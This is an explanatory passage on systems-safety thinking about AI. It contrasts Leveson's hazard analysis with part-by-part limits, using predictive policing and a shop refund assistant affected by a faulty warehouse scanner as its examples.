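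The engineer Nancy Leveson objects to analysing safety part by part. She argues that safety emerges from how machines, people and institutions interact, so reliable parts can still form a dangerous system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI, using the example of software that predicts where crime will occur. Developers may correct the model's output for bias, but biased police practices can still lead to more arrests in some neighbourhoods, and the arrest records then become training data for the next model. Limiting the model's tools or memory would not stop this feedback loop.

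The same thing could happen at the shop. If a warehouse scanner fails, hundreds of delivered parcels may appear lost. Customers who notice can claim refunds, and the policy check approves the claims because the tracking data don't record a delivery. The assistant stays within its permissions throughout, so an analyst who looked only at the assistant would find nothing wrong.

Leveson's objection is right that an analysis should start with hazards, which she defines as states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions around it. The designer has to identify those states before choosing limits. For the shop, one such state is paying refunds on parcels that have arrived. Identifying it leads the designer to examine the scanner and the tracking data, which a list of the assistant's tools would not include.

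But small parts make that wider analysis easier. The shop's analysts can list what a four-tool assistant might do after receiving false tracking data. If the assistant had 40 tools and a shared memory, they would also have to consider whether it might change the tracking data, cancel replacement parcels or pass the error to other agents. Leveson's definition itself encourages designers to remove hazards where they can.

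A limit can also contain an accident that nobody foresaw. If the payment service caps total refunds at £1,000 a day, the broken scanner can't cost the shop more than that each day. But once the cap is reached, honest customers have to wait for their refunds, and their complaints may be the first sign that something in the warehouse has failed.
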